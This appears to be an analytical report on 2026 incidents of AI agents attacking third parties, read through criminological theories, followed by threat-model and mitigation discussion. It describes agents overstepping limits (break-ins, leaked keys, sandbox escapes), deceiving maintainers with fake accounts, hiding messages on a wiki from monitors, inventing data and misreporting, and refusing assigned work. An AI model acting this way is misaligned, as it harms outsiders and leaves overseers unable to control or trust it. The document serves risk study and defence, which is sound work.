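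One agent targeted an outsider because he interfered. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned a maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent then used a second false identity to contradict him. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, which included a plan to wait a few minutes before posting so that the two accounts would seem independent. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still rejected the code.

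This agent attacked guardians and tried to hide the evidence, as the goal account predicts, but these were guardians of the software project and had no power to shut the agent down or retrain it. Its only reason to deceive them was that they stood between it and what it took to be the solution. The case therefore supports the opportunity account's prediction that agents act against guardians who get in the way of the task. Such attacks can be nearly as unpleasant for the guardians as those the goal account predicts.

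In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, an error in the instructions prohibited the intended way into the network, so the agent believed there was no permitted solution. That would make it another innovator in Merton's sense. However, UK AISI found that agents sometimes took unsanctioned actions even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so a blocked task makes these attacks easier to understand but isn't necessary for them.

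Agents in other runs chose targets that earlier agents had made easy to reach. One Mythos 5 agent left a credential for a GitHub account in a public file, and agents in separate runs found it and took over the account. GPT-5.6 Sol used the same kind of leftover credential to check whether a system in the exercise was fetching updates from GitHub. None of these agents needed to care about the account's owner, which was another agent.

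UK AISI's test gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's suggestion in July that its own models would probably have stayed off the internet if it had told them clearly which systems were in scope. According to OpenAI, UK AISI's instructions identified the networks that agents could attack and named several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain how agents could use the internet. The agents seem to have treated this omission as permission, much as Opus 4.7 did when it found a website it could reach.

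No agent attacked UK AISI's own systems, whereas OpenAI's agents began with a repository inside OpenAI, which they needed in order to reach the internet. This is only weak evidence against standing goals, because an agent that wanted to interfere with its testers might have decided that it couldn't get past the isolation around their systems.

Newer models have behaved better in follow-up work on this incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. If they were behaving better because of the test, the improvement protects real maintainers less than the results suggest.

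### Google's and Meta's models

Models from Meta and Google have also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. According to Scientific American, a testing error had given the model internet access, and it exploited a security flaw at the other company. In September, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google's model had done something similar to three companies.

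Including the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, models from four developers have attacked outsiders during hacking tests, so a goal peculiar to one company's models is unlikely to explain the attacks in general. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the agents had reached the internet in different ways, but that in every case nobody was monitoring them properly. In the terms of routine activity theory, the agents were likely offenders, the internet contained suitable targets, and the testers had removed the guardian.

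### What a hacking test can reveal

A hacking test can't show how often agents attack people without being asked to attack anything, because the tester has told the agent to break into a computer and has usually switched off safeguards that would make it refuse. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the British agents attacked real targets under these conditions.

The capture-the-flag format partly shapes an agent's choice of unauthorised target. These exercises reward people for finding routes that the organisers didn't expect, and they often include realistic companies, websites and employees. An agent familiar with these exercises may assume that anything it can reach is part of the game. Some of the victims in 2026 were therefore attacked because agents misunderstood what was in the exercise. This makes the agents less sinister but no less predictable, because they consistently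 favoured targets that were reachable and seemed relevant to the flag.

The tests are more informative about what agents do with access once they have it. These agents had many hours, an open internet connection and other people's credentials, which is close to the level of access at which an agent with a standing goal should act on it. They could have tried to copy themselves somewhere safe or accumulate computing power. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to avoid oversight. This is reasonably good evidence that these models didn't have strong, impatient standing goals. It is much weaker evidence against patient ones, because a patient agent would expect the testers to read its transcript and would have little to gain from attacking a stranger's database.

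Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out an attack, but its own experiments give some reason for doubt. It gave models tasks in software engineering, data engineering and running computer systems, none of them hacking exercises, that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to do this, but in its published figures the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70% of runs. Because every task was impossible by permitted means, these rates apply to agents that are stuck and don't measure how often agents get stuck in ordinary work.

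## Targets chosen by agents doing ordinary work

In 2026, AI agents also acted against outsiders while looking up public statistics or contributing code to open-source software. Nobody had told these agents to break into anything, so their choice of targets is easier to interpret than in a hacking test. But the evidence is thinner. Much of it is traces that agents left on public websites, and most of the rest comes from short reports by the companies whose agents misbehaved.

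### Websites that held the missing data

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, studied the public records of a security service that opens and scans web addresses. Agents used the service to reach pages they couldn't open themselves. The study, published by the AI research organisation Transluce, found about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents.

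Most of these agents seem to have been answering questions that required obscure figures. On 6 March, for example, one was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It requested the data directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, and finally used a small program of its own. In three later cases, agents that couldn't get data by normal means tried to exploit security flaws in the website that held it. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added two more cases, which the researchers found through a Portuguese web archive that agents had also used as a relay.

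| Target | Date in 2026 | What happened | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | Agents probed for flaws after failing to retrieve data | No direct link |
| Data USA, a public statistics website | 28 May | Agents made 12 probes after a badly formed query | Shares targets, tactics and timing with agents that OpenAI confirmed were its own |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Agents wanted divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of their 899 requests contained attacks | Similar tactics, but no confident attribution |
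| US Department of Education | 17 June | Agents made one crude attempt among more than 200,000 requests for school statistics | Many requests carried a tag beginning with "oai" |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Agents probed for a flaw minutes after a security service blocked a download | Same evidence as for Data USA |

All five attempts apparently failed. But private scans don't appear in the public records, so Cable and colleagues can't rule out other attempts that succeeded.

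In every case, the agents attacked the organisation that had what they were looking for, as a spy would. The health institute also had an easier way in. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that after the failed probe, the agent got the same public file from the institute's pre-production server, a separate server normally used for testing. This was displacement to a different server of the same victim.

The evidence of motive is strongest in the Department of Education case because it doesn't depend on a model's account of its own reasoning. The requests match a question in DeepSearchQA, Google's public test of web research, about which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment in 2017–18. More than 10,000 requests carried the "oai" tag, and 99.6% of those used combinations of the settings needed to answer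 the question. The agents almost certainly targeted the department because it had the answer to a test question.

Cable and colleagues also found agents using aggressive methods short of hacking on the websites of the White House, the Departments of War and Justice, and the Securities and Exchange Commission. They found no case in these records where agents obtained anything that wasn't already public, although an agent that wants power might choose the same targets. The records are also biased because they come from services that agents used to fetch web pages, and an agent with a different aim might never have used those services.

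The agents' methods became more aggressive over time. In November 2025, agents may have used the scanning service only to look things up. By March they were bypassing access limits, and by May they were probing for security flaws. Cable and colleagues think this is consistent with agents learning the behaviour over one or more training runs, but not proof of it. If training did reward such methods, the agents may have learned to use them habitually without acquiring a lasting goal. They would then have no preferred kind of victim and would act against whoever held the data for their next task.

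### The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal

On the day Transluce published the first study, Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent gained access in June and opened both public and non-public files, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026).

The Australian announcement and the incident that Cable and colleagues found probably describe separate events, perhaps involving agents with related tasks, although the researchers thought the two probably overlapped. In the announced incident, the agent got into the Medicare portal, which Services Australia runs. The researchers found a failed probe in June against the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and saw no sign of a successful attack on it. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls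 OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the Medicare breach may have extended to three other government systems, and the institute's could be among them.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the Medicare break-in to 18 July instead of June. The official transcript is the better source for the date.

The OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian Medicare portal seems to have chosen it for its data, just as other agents chose statistics websites for theirs. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that OpenAI's research team had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines, and the portal held data on health spending and drug subsidies. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said that the agent turned to unauthorised access when it couldn't get the information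 it was looking for, which was "not sitting behind a particularly high fence".

The non-public files weren't very sensitive, and Marles said the information had since become public. The files would have been of little use to an agent seeking lasting power, but they were relevant to the task and poorly protected, and nobody intervened. OpenAI learned of the break-in only in August, while reviewing its models' activity, and the Australian security agencies didn't detect it before OpenAI told the government in September.

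### Why agents gathered on neglected wikis

Some agents doing web research also looked for places to leave messages for one another. Between May and early July, agents from OpenAI turned DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, into a message board. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the findings of the Nightingale collective, the independent researchers who discovered the message board. The agents posted answers to help one another finish their tasks, which their messages suggested had a time limit.

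The researchers counted 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), or about 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were exchanging information on subjects such as construction wages, which fits Willison's description of a web research test much better than Ars Technica's description of the activity as probably part of a hacking test.

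DseWiki suited the agents because anyone could edit it, few people were likely to notice, and its old software accepted their edits even though OpenAI had tried to prevent them from posting online. Willison thinks the agents deliberately searched for wikis with this weakness. How they settled on DseWiki is unclear, but training may have taught the model which wiki to use, so that new agents knew where to look from the start.

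The agents used other sites in similar ways. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents made almost 30 edits to help each other with tasks. On simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported that more than ten sites had been newly discovered and that the behaviour there didn't amount to hacking. Volunteers were still finding sites then, so these are minimum figures.

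Neglected wikis are almost the opposite of the targets that instrumental convergence predicts, since they hold no money, little computing power and no authority over the agents. They were useful because the agents could write there without anyone noticing. They resemble the outdated cellular modems that human hackers use as relays, although the agents used the wikis to exchange answers rather than to disguise attacks.

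A human moderator eventually noticed and started deleting pages in alphabetical order. Agents on DseWiki worked out the order and made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ", which the moderator would reach last. The posts also discussed ways to impersonate moderators and attack the wiki.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that agents exchanged tips on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. This is more favourable to the goal account than most of the evidence from hacking tests. METR found very few signs of such concealment in the Hugging Face attack. But agents that only wanted to finish their tests had a reason to avoid both the moderator and human monitors, because the moderator was deleting answers they needed and a monitor at OpenAI could have closed the board.

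Activity on the wiki stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. According to Nolan, it stopped after people or organisations with links to OpenAI visited the wiki, which suggests that the company had found the board and intervened.

OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. It called the incident an example of misalignment, similar to others it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. It also denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Later that month, OpenAI introduced a framework for investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour.

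### Leaked keys and invented figures

Agents sometimes used credentials that strangers had left exposed. According to Nolan's report on the additional websites, the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found agents searching the web for API keys, passcodes that give software access to an account or database. The agents used these keys to get around restrictions on automated access and collect public crime statistics from an FBI website.

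These agents chose the FBI's website because it had the relevant data, but whose key they used depended on who had exposed one. One owner had left a key on an obscure page of the code-sharing site GitHub. A single action can therefore affect one party because of the agent's task and another because that party was careless.

The agents also left one user's key in a log that anyone could read, while sending tens of thousands of requests to a news page at Vanderbilt University. If they exposed the key by accident, its owner was a bystander victim of the exposure, but would still have been a target when the agents used the key.

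A model inside OpenAI went further on 15 May, when someone asked it for earnings figures for different counties. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid's summary of OpenAI's report, the model tried disposable email addresses, searched GitHub for leaked keys and logged in with one, but still couldn't get the data. It then invented nine figures and claimed to have copied them from a chart on the website.

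The agent's last target was the person who had asked for the figures. Lying to them required no password or security flaw, because the agent was already expected to write them an answer. Even if a developer locks down every outside system, the agent can still lie to the user, so preventing break-ins could shift some misbehaviour towards false reports. This agent tried several other methods first, which suggests that it would have used real data if it could have obtained it.

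OpenAI found another form of deception while training GPT-5.6 Sol. When an agent's working memory fills up, the agent writes a summary so that it can continue. Some summaries contained instructions to hide mistakes, and one proposed inventing historical data and being "transparent only if asked". The agents often followed these instructions. OpenAI suspects that deceptive answers had earned higher rewards. If so, this would be a lasting habit of deceiving whoever checks the work to get good scores.

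Such deception targets overseers, as the goal account predicts, but the agents' purpose seems to have been much narrower than escaping control. The behaviour was still hard to catch. OpenAI's monitor covered only 20% of samples and did not detect the problem for six weeks.

### Jobs that a sub-agent deleted

An accident can look like an attack on a colleague. At Anthropic, an employee's agent started several sub-agents to carry out parts of its work. The sub-agents had old instructions that let them bypass permission checks. One sub-agent deleted other computing jobs, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, who think this was probably unintentional.

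If the sub-agent deleted the jobs by mistake, their owners were bystanders, and neither the goal account nor the opportunity account would explain why it harmed them in particular. Missing permission checks would still explain why the mistake could do so much damage. The deletions could look like an attempt to acquire computing power, because deleting jobs can free up capacity.

Evidence that the sub-agent deleted the largest jobs, used the freed capacity, or did the same thing in repeated runs would better support a deliberate attack. Lemieux and Abouzeid have little confidence in any explanation of this case and only moderate confidence that an agent acted autonomously.

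### The maintainer who closed a pull request

In February 2026, an agent apparently published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the popular open-source charting library matplotlib. Shambaugh had closed the agent's pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. Unlike the agents in training and tests, this one was in public use, running on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents.

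If the agent acted by itself, its choice of target makes sense because Shambaugh had blocked its contribution and it could attack him in public without access to his computer. The agent might have written the post to make him reconsider, which would fit the opportunity account. It might also have been retaliating, which neither account explains well, because punishing someone doesn't by itself complete a task or increase an agent's power.

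A person may have directed the agent. Its operator was anonymous at first and later came forward, and Lemieux and Abouzeid rate their confidence that an autonomous agent was responsible as low. The operator could have suggested the post, or given the agent general instructions that encouraged it to fight back. If the operator chose Shambaugh, the case is not evidence of how agents choose targets.

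Like the maintainers in the British hacking test, Shambaugh could reject an agent's code but had no power over the agent. Maintainers may therefore face pressure from agents they have never used, even if those agents are not trying to escape control.

### What collections of incidents record

Of the 18 incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid coded, only the matplotlib case involved a deployed agent. The others came from training, testing, experiments or internal use at AI companies. This is weak evidence of how often deployed agents misbehave, because companies monitor their own tests and can choose what to disclose, while ordinary users may not notice or report an agent's misconduct.

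The collection shows a rough pattern. Agents that crossed boundaries to complete tasks usually put third parties at risk, while agents that invented data or hid mistakes acted against the user or developer they were working for. This partly supports the goal account's prediction about overseers, though deceiving whoever checks the work is also an easy way to finish a task.

Lemieux and Abouzeid selected incidents in which an agent broke a rule, so they can't compare these with cases where an agent had the same opportunity and behaved well. They also required each incident to have an accessible primary source, which favours cases that companies and researchers documented in detail.

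Broader databases depend heavily on what journalists write. The AI Incident Database's entry on the wiki episode collects news reports and a statement from OpenAI. Such entries are useful for finding incidents, but news reports usually describe the targets an agent chose and leave out those it passed over.

Automated collection can also introduce serious errors. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise incidents, and two of its entries cover the same wiki episode. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the episode to spring 2024, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. Anyone counting these entries would record one episode as two incidents, each in the wrong year.

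The developers probably have the most useful records. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI was reviewing petabytes of agent logs, expected this to take months, and had been notifying dozens of third parties. Such logs could also include cases where agents had a chance to attack someone and didn't. Researchers would need those cases to estimate how access, task proximity and guardians affect which targets agents choose.

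### Signs of aims beyond the task

Few of these incidents involved an agent acquiring computing power or money without permission. In one case described by METR, Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of credits during an evaluation, found free computing power online although it recognised that this violated its instructions, and then passed the evaluation. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will take resources, but this agent had an immediate use for them. The case would be much stronger evidence of a standing goal of acquiring resources if the agent had kept taking computing power after it had enough to finish.

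Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reported that OpenAI's agents may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange in September. An attack on an exchange would not by itself show that the agents wanted money. Exchanges also hold data about prices and trades, and other OpenAI agents had repeatedly attacked websites to get data.

Some agents have made money at other people's expense because of the work they were doing. In economic experiments, pricing agents reached prices above the competitive level without an agreement between them. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Fable 5 justified price-fixing after calling it unethical. Higher prices harm consumers, but an agent assigned to earn a profit can raise them without having a standing goal of accumulating money.

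In a stranger case from OpenAI, a model inserted instructions into 27 of the summaries that agents write to continue their work. One of these described a persona "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots" and told it to disregard constraints. Lemieux and Abouzeid consider this the case in their collection closest to Merton's rebel, who replaces both the approved goals and means. The persona may reflect a standing goal, but it is weak evidence of one unless the agent pursues the same aim in other tasks.

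Anthropic found more persistent behaviour in an experiment where Claude agents had to invent new ways for a model to be misaligned. In its reasoning, one agent expressed discomfort with the task, and it refused to continue. Later agents that shared a notebook with it also refused, and staff took three days to notice because the experiment's measurements looked normal.

The assigned task can't explain this refusal, since the agents were declining to do it. They may have refused because they were all averse to creating harmful behaviour, much as the Claude judges described earlier mislabelled transcripts to protect behaviour they approved of. The refusal may have spread through the notebook, or similar agents may have reacted to the same task in the same way. Either way, the agents withheld work from their developer without trying to gain resources or avoid shutdown, so an agent can have aims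 beyond its task without having the goals that instrumental convergence predicts it will pursue first.

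## What the evidence changes in threat models

A threat model has to cover attacks that haven't happened yet, so the usefulness of one based on past incidents depends on how well those incidents represent future ones. The cases from 2026 are good evidence of which kinds of targets agents can act against, but much weaker evidence of how often they do so, or why.

### How the incidents match theories of crime

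Lemieux and Abouzeid drew their 18 incidents from cases documented between February and September 2026. They excluded cases known only through the press and cases of human-directed misuse. Both authors coded every incident independently, then resolved their disagreements.

They then rated how well 11 families of criminological theory matched the incidents. A theory "fit" if a primary source directly documented what the theory describes. It fit partially if they had to infer this or saw it only in controlled settings, and it broke down if it needed an assumption that the record contradicts.

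Theories about opportunity and control fit the incidents best. For the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, sources documented that no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning, that the package repository gave them a way onto the internet, and that Hugging Face's security system picked up signs of the attack without alerting the staff on call. Lemieux and Abouzeid rated Merton's theory only a partial fit, because the incidents don't establish that the agents' tasks were impossible rather than unsolved so far, or that a blocked goal affects agents the way it affects people. Self-control theory, which expects offenders to be impulsive, fit poorly because the agents kept at a task for 10 to 34 hours.

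This result supports the opportunity account less than it seems to. An exposed password leaves a trace that anyone can document, while a standing goal doesn't. A scale that gives higher ratings for direct documentation will therefore tend to favour theories about situations, even if goals matter just as much. Lemieux and Abouzeid present their comparison only as a check on whether the incidents fit the pattern each theory describes, not as a test of the theories.

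They also treated who acted and why as separate questions. Their summary of the evidence has 16 entries, some covering several incidents. They have high confidence that an AI agent was responsible in 13 of these, but high confidence in the explanation for only one, which covers economic experiments on pricing agents.

Other explanations fit many of the incidents equally well. One is reward hacking, in which a model exploits the signal that developers use to train or score it. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept that reward hacking explains both the invented earnings figures and the attempts to fool a grader in the Hugging Face case at least as well as Merton's theory does. Faulty test software and unclear permissions could explain much of what happened in the Anthropic and British tests. Agents that behaved alike may have learned from one another, or they may have been copies of one model reacting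 in the same way to the same situation.

None of these explanations requires an agent that wants lasting power, so they don't support the goal account. But the fix depends on the cause. The developer should correct the scoring if the agent was reward hacking, or provide a permitted way to do the task if the agent had none.

### Incidents that never reach the record

An attack enters the public record only if someone detects it and someone discloses it. How likely each is depends on the target. A website's owner can notice an attack and announce it, but if an agent tampers with a developer's internal monitor, only the developer can see the evidence.

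Suppose agents attack outsiders 60 times in a year and their developers' oversight systems 20 times. If half of the attacks on outsiders become public but only a tenth of those on oversight do, the public record will show 30 attacks on outsiders and two on oversight, a ratio of 15 to one when the true ratio is three to one. The record could instead overstate the share of attacks on oversight, since developers presumably look hardest for attacks on their own safeguards.

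Even a victim that investigates thoroughly can miss a lot at first. Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the secrets it later recovered by reproducing the attackers' decoding method. Reporting laws don't make up for this. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but Lemieux and Abouzeid think nearly every incident in their collection falls outside the law's definition.

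The evidence also lacks uneventful runs to compare with the incidents. Even if 16 of the 18 incidents had involved an exposed password, the passwords might have made no difference to whether agents attacked. If agents had encountered an exposed password in 1,600 runs and none in another 200, the rate of incidents would be 1% in both groups.

According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, only UK AISI's report gives the number of runs, which this kind of calculation requires. Anthropic published how many transcripts it searched, but not how many of the agents in them could have attacked an outsider. The best evidence that opportunity causes attacks therefore comes from experiments and replays in which researchers changed one feature of the situation. The incidents mainly show that similar behavior occurs outside the laboratory.

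### Where existing threat models get their targets

Some threat models start with an agent that already wants to escape. One published loss-of-control matrix follows the structure of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that security teams use. It assumes an agent whose goals conflict with its developer's and sets out what the agent might do at six stages: learning about its surroundings, evading oversight, acquiring resources, copying data out, replicating itself and making itself hard to remove. In this matrix, the agent's goals determine its targets, while access only limits which techniques it can use.

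An agent in the early stages of this matrix is hard to tell apart from one that is stuck on a task. In 2026, agents that were apparently only trying to finish a task also explored their surroundings and collected credentials. A security team that sees an agent searching for passwords therefore can't conclude that it will go on to replicate itself.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, start from access instead. They think researchers understand AI systems' capabilities and tendencies too poorly to build on, so they look at three things outside the system: the setting where it works, the resources it could use to affect the world, and what it has permission to do with them. Their main advice is to give a system only the permissions its task requires.

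*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes using existing tests for a particular kind of work to identify which of these resources and permissions deserve attention. This can produce a list of possible targets without a theory of what the agent wants, but on its own it gives little reason to expect an agent to attack one reachable system before another.

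Developers' sabotage risk reports combine goals with access. Anthropic began with a trial run by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which rated the risk from its models as very low but not fully negligible. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on Claude Opus 4.6 with eight pathways to serious harm, which METR (2026) reviewed. In these pathways, a model might:

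- do poor work across safety research in general;
- sabotage selected safety projects;
- leave weaknesses in code for later models to use;
- corrupt the training data of later models;
- copy itself out of the company;
- keep running inside the company without permission;
- sabotage research at other AI developers;
- interfere with decisions in major governments.

Anthropic chose pathways that could contribute to a catastrophe later, so the list ranks targets by their consequences rather than by how soon an agent would attack them. That is reasonable for a report on catastrophic risk, but it leaves out most of the victims of 2026, such as the owners of dormant wikis and statistics websites.

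Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, shows how goals and access enter the assessment. The model must attempt a harmful action, and the attempt must succeed:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, if attempted)

Evidence about the model's motives mostly affects the estimated probability that it will try to cause harm, while evidence about monitoring and security mostly affects the estimated probability that it would succeed. Anthropic couldn't rule out any pathway for lack of access, because the model had the opportunity to take most of the actions involved. It relied more on evidence that the model wouldn't try. For example, it checked whether the model's training tasks rewarded seeking power, and found none that scored highly for this.

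The misbehaviour Anthropic observed was mostly working around obstacles to a task. In fewer than two of every million responses, the model was dishonest about this or made it harder to notice. But Anthropic recognised that a task-driven agent could end up on one of the serious pathways by accident. It might bypass a security restriction and leave a permanent weakness behind, or start an unmonitored copy of itself because its permissions were too narrow.

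This may explain one of the report's ratings. Anthropic considered the model's likely unwillingness to act a moderate safeguard against five of the six pathways the report covered, but only a weak one against the sixth, in which the model runs inside the company without authorisation. Anthropic was more confident that the model wouldn't use such a deployment to do harm.

That assessment came out in April, before the summer's break-ins. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next full report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

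METR's Frontier Risk Report also focuses on agents running without authorisation, which METR calls a rogue deployment. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

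80,000 Hours' commentary on these findings, *Landmark new METR report*, groups them under motive, opportunity and means. The motive came largely from the agents' tasks. METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. METR thus kept computing power outside human control as a target, as the goal account predicts, but supported it with a motive from the opportunity account.

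### A ranking for an agent that maintains software

A hypothetical company sells booking software to dental clinics and has an agent that fixes bugs and releases new versions. The agent can edit the code and its tests, read the company's internal wiki, write to staff and download packages from the internet. It has no permission to open customers' records.

To predict a misaligned agent's first targets, a company can list the places where the agent's work might stall, then check what is near each place and who is guarding it.

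| Where the work stalls | What lies nearby | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| A test fails although the code is correct | The test and the agent's own code | A reviewer who reads the changes |
| The reviewer wants evidence that a fix works | The report that the agent writes | The reviewer, who mostly relies on that report |
| A bug appears only with real customer records | An old database password on the wiki | The database's owner, who rarely checks logins |
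| The bug is in a package from outside the company | The volunteer who maintains the package | The volunteer |
| The monitoring system halts a release | The monitoring system's settings | The security team |

The company can then estimate how often the agent will act against each target:

first actions = number of stalled tasks × P(the agent acts against the target, if stalled)

The figures below are invented, and apply to 1,000 tasks.

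| Target | Stalled tasks | Chance of acting | Expected first actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failing test | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| The reviewer, through a false report | 30 | 5% | 1.5 |
| Customer records, through the old password | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| The outside volunteer | 5 | 2% | 0.1 |
| The monitoring system | 2 | 1% | 0.02 |

The failing test comes first because it stalls the most tasks and is the easiest to get around, either by editing it or by writing code just to pass it. The monitoring system comes last because it rarely blocks anything and the security team protects it well.

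Evidence from real use gives some support to the password's high position. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model sending unauthorised emails to complete tasks and aggressively acquiring authentication tokens, a kind of digital key, during internal use.

The order of likely targets depends on the quality of the company's own systems. If the company repaired most of its faulty tests, so that only 5 tasks in 1,000 stalled on them, the expected number of actions against tests would fall from 4 to 0.5. The reviewer and the customer records would then be more likely targets than the tests. The chance that an agent acts also differs greatly between models, so the company needs to measure it for the model it uses.

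A list based on standing goals starts with the monitoring system and the security team, for the same reasons as in the currency converter example. Credentials come next, especially any that control permissions or pay for computing power. The agent might also target the company's code to leave itself a way back in. The failing test and the volunteer's package come last.

Access changes this list too. The sabotage reports include a model copying itself out of its developer's systems. But if the dental software company uses the model over the internet, the model's files aren't on the company's computers, so even an agent that badly wanted to copy itself would have to start somewhere else.

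Both lists include the old password, which is useful to a stuck agent and to one that wants more power. Removing it is therefore a sensible early step whichever account is right. If the agent uses the password, the company should check whether it opens only the record it needs or keeps exploring the database after fixing the bug. Continued exploration would suggest that it has another aim.

### What each account recommends

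| Measure | If opportunity determines the target | If a standing goal does |
|---|---|---|
| Stating which systems are in scope | Helps agents that would otherwise treat access as permission | Has little effect on the agent's aims |
| Giving the agent tasks it can solve | Removes the main reason to misbehave | Leaves the agent's aims unchanged |
| Letting it stop without losing credit | Gives a stuck agent a permitted way out | Has little effect, since the agent isn't acting because it's stuck |
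| Removing exposed credentials | Removes easy detours around an obstacle | Makes wider access harder to gain |
| Protecting monitors, access controls and backups | Matters mainly when these systems block a task | Is the most urgent measure |

The opportunity account has an advantage here because most of the measures based on it are cheap and also improve the agent's ordinary work. For example, a company should want to know about faulty tests even if no agent ever cheats on them.

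In the case of the invented earnings figures, Lemieux and Abouzeid think the easiest point to intervene was after the agent failed to get the data and before it searched for leaked keys. An agent that could earn credit for reporting failure at that point would have less reason to continue. At the dental software company, the equivalent point is when the agent finds that it can't reproduce a bug without customer records.

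There is some evidence that such measures work in combination. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite a hundredfold reduction at OpenAI when the agents ran inside the software the company uses for its products. Running them there changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. Lemieux and Abouzeid also recommend checking for displacement after every new safeguard. For the dental software company, this would mean watching whether false reports increase after it locks the tests.

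Attempts to fix the agent itself can backfire. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an experiment in which researchers penalised a model for expressing bad intentions in its reasoning. The model learned to hide its intentions and continued to misbehave. A developer that wants to learn from an agent's reasoning should therefore avoid rewarding or punishing the agent for that reasoning. This holds on both accounts, because the developer needs reliable evidence of motive to tell which account applies.

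Pistillo and colleagues recommend measures for government agencies that also don't depend on settling the question. They want agencies to test models in the conditions where they'll work, monitor them continuously, and maintain controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past the tests and monitoring. They note that most existing insider-risk programmes were written for people, so an AI model with the same access as a cleared employee may receive less scrutiny.

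### Why unlikely targets stay on the list

A list of likely first targets is a poor guide to spending if some attacks do far more damage than others. Suppose the dental software company assigns a damage figure to each kind of attack, with cheating on a test set at 1.

| Target | Expected first actions | Damage per attack | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failing test | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| The reviewer | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
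| Customer records | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| The outside volunteer | 0.1 | 50 | 5 |
| The monitoring system | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 |

An attack on the monitoring system is 200 times less likely than cheating on a test, but it accounts for five times as much expected damage. It could leave the company unable to detect anything the agent did afterwards.

Stix and colleagues rate loss-of-control scenarios on severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Persistence is a good reason to protect some targets in advance. A reviewer can reverse a bad change to a test the next morning, so checking afterwards often suffices. Anthropic considers monitoring after the fact unsuitable for actions that nobody can undo.

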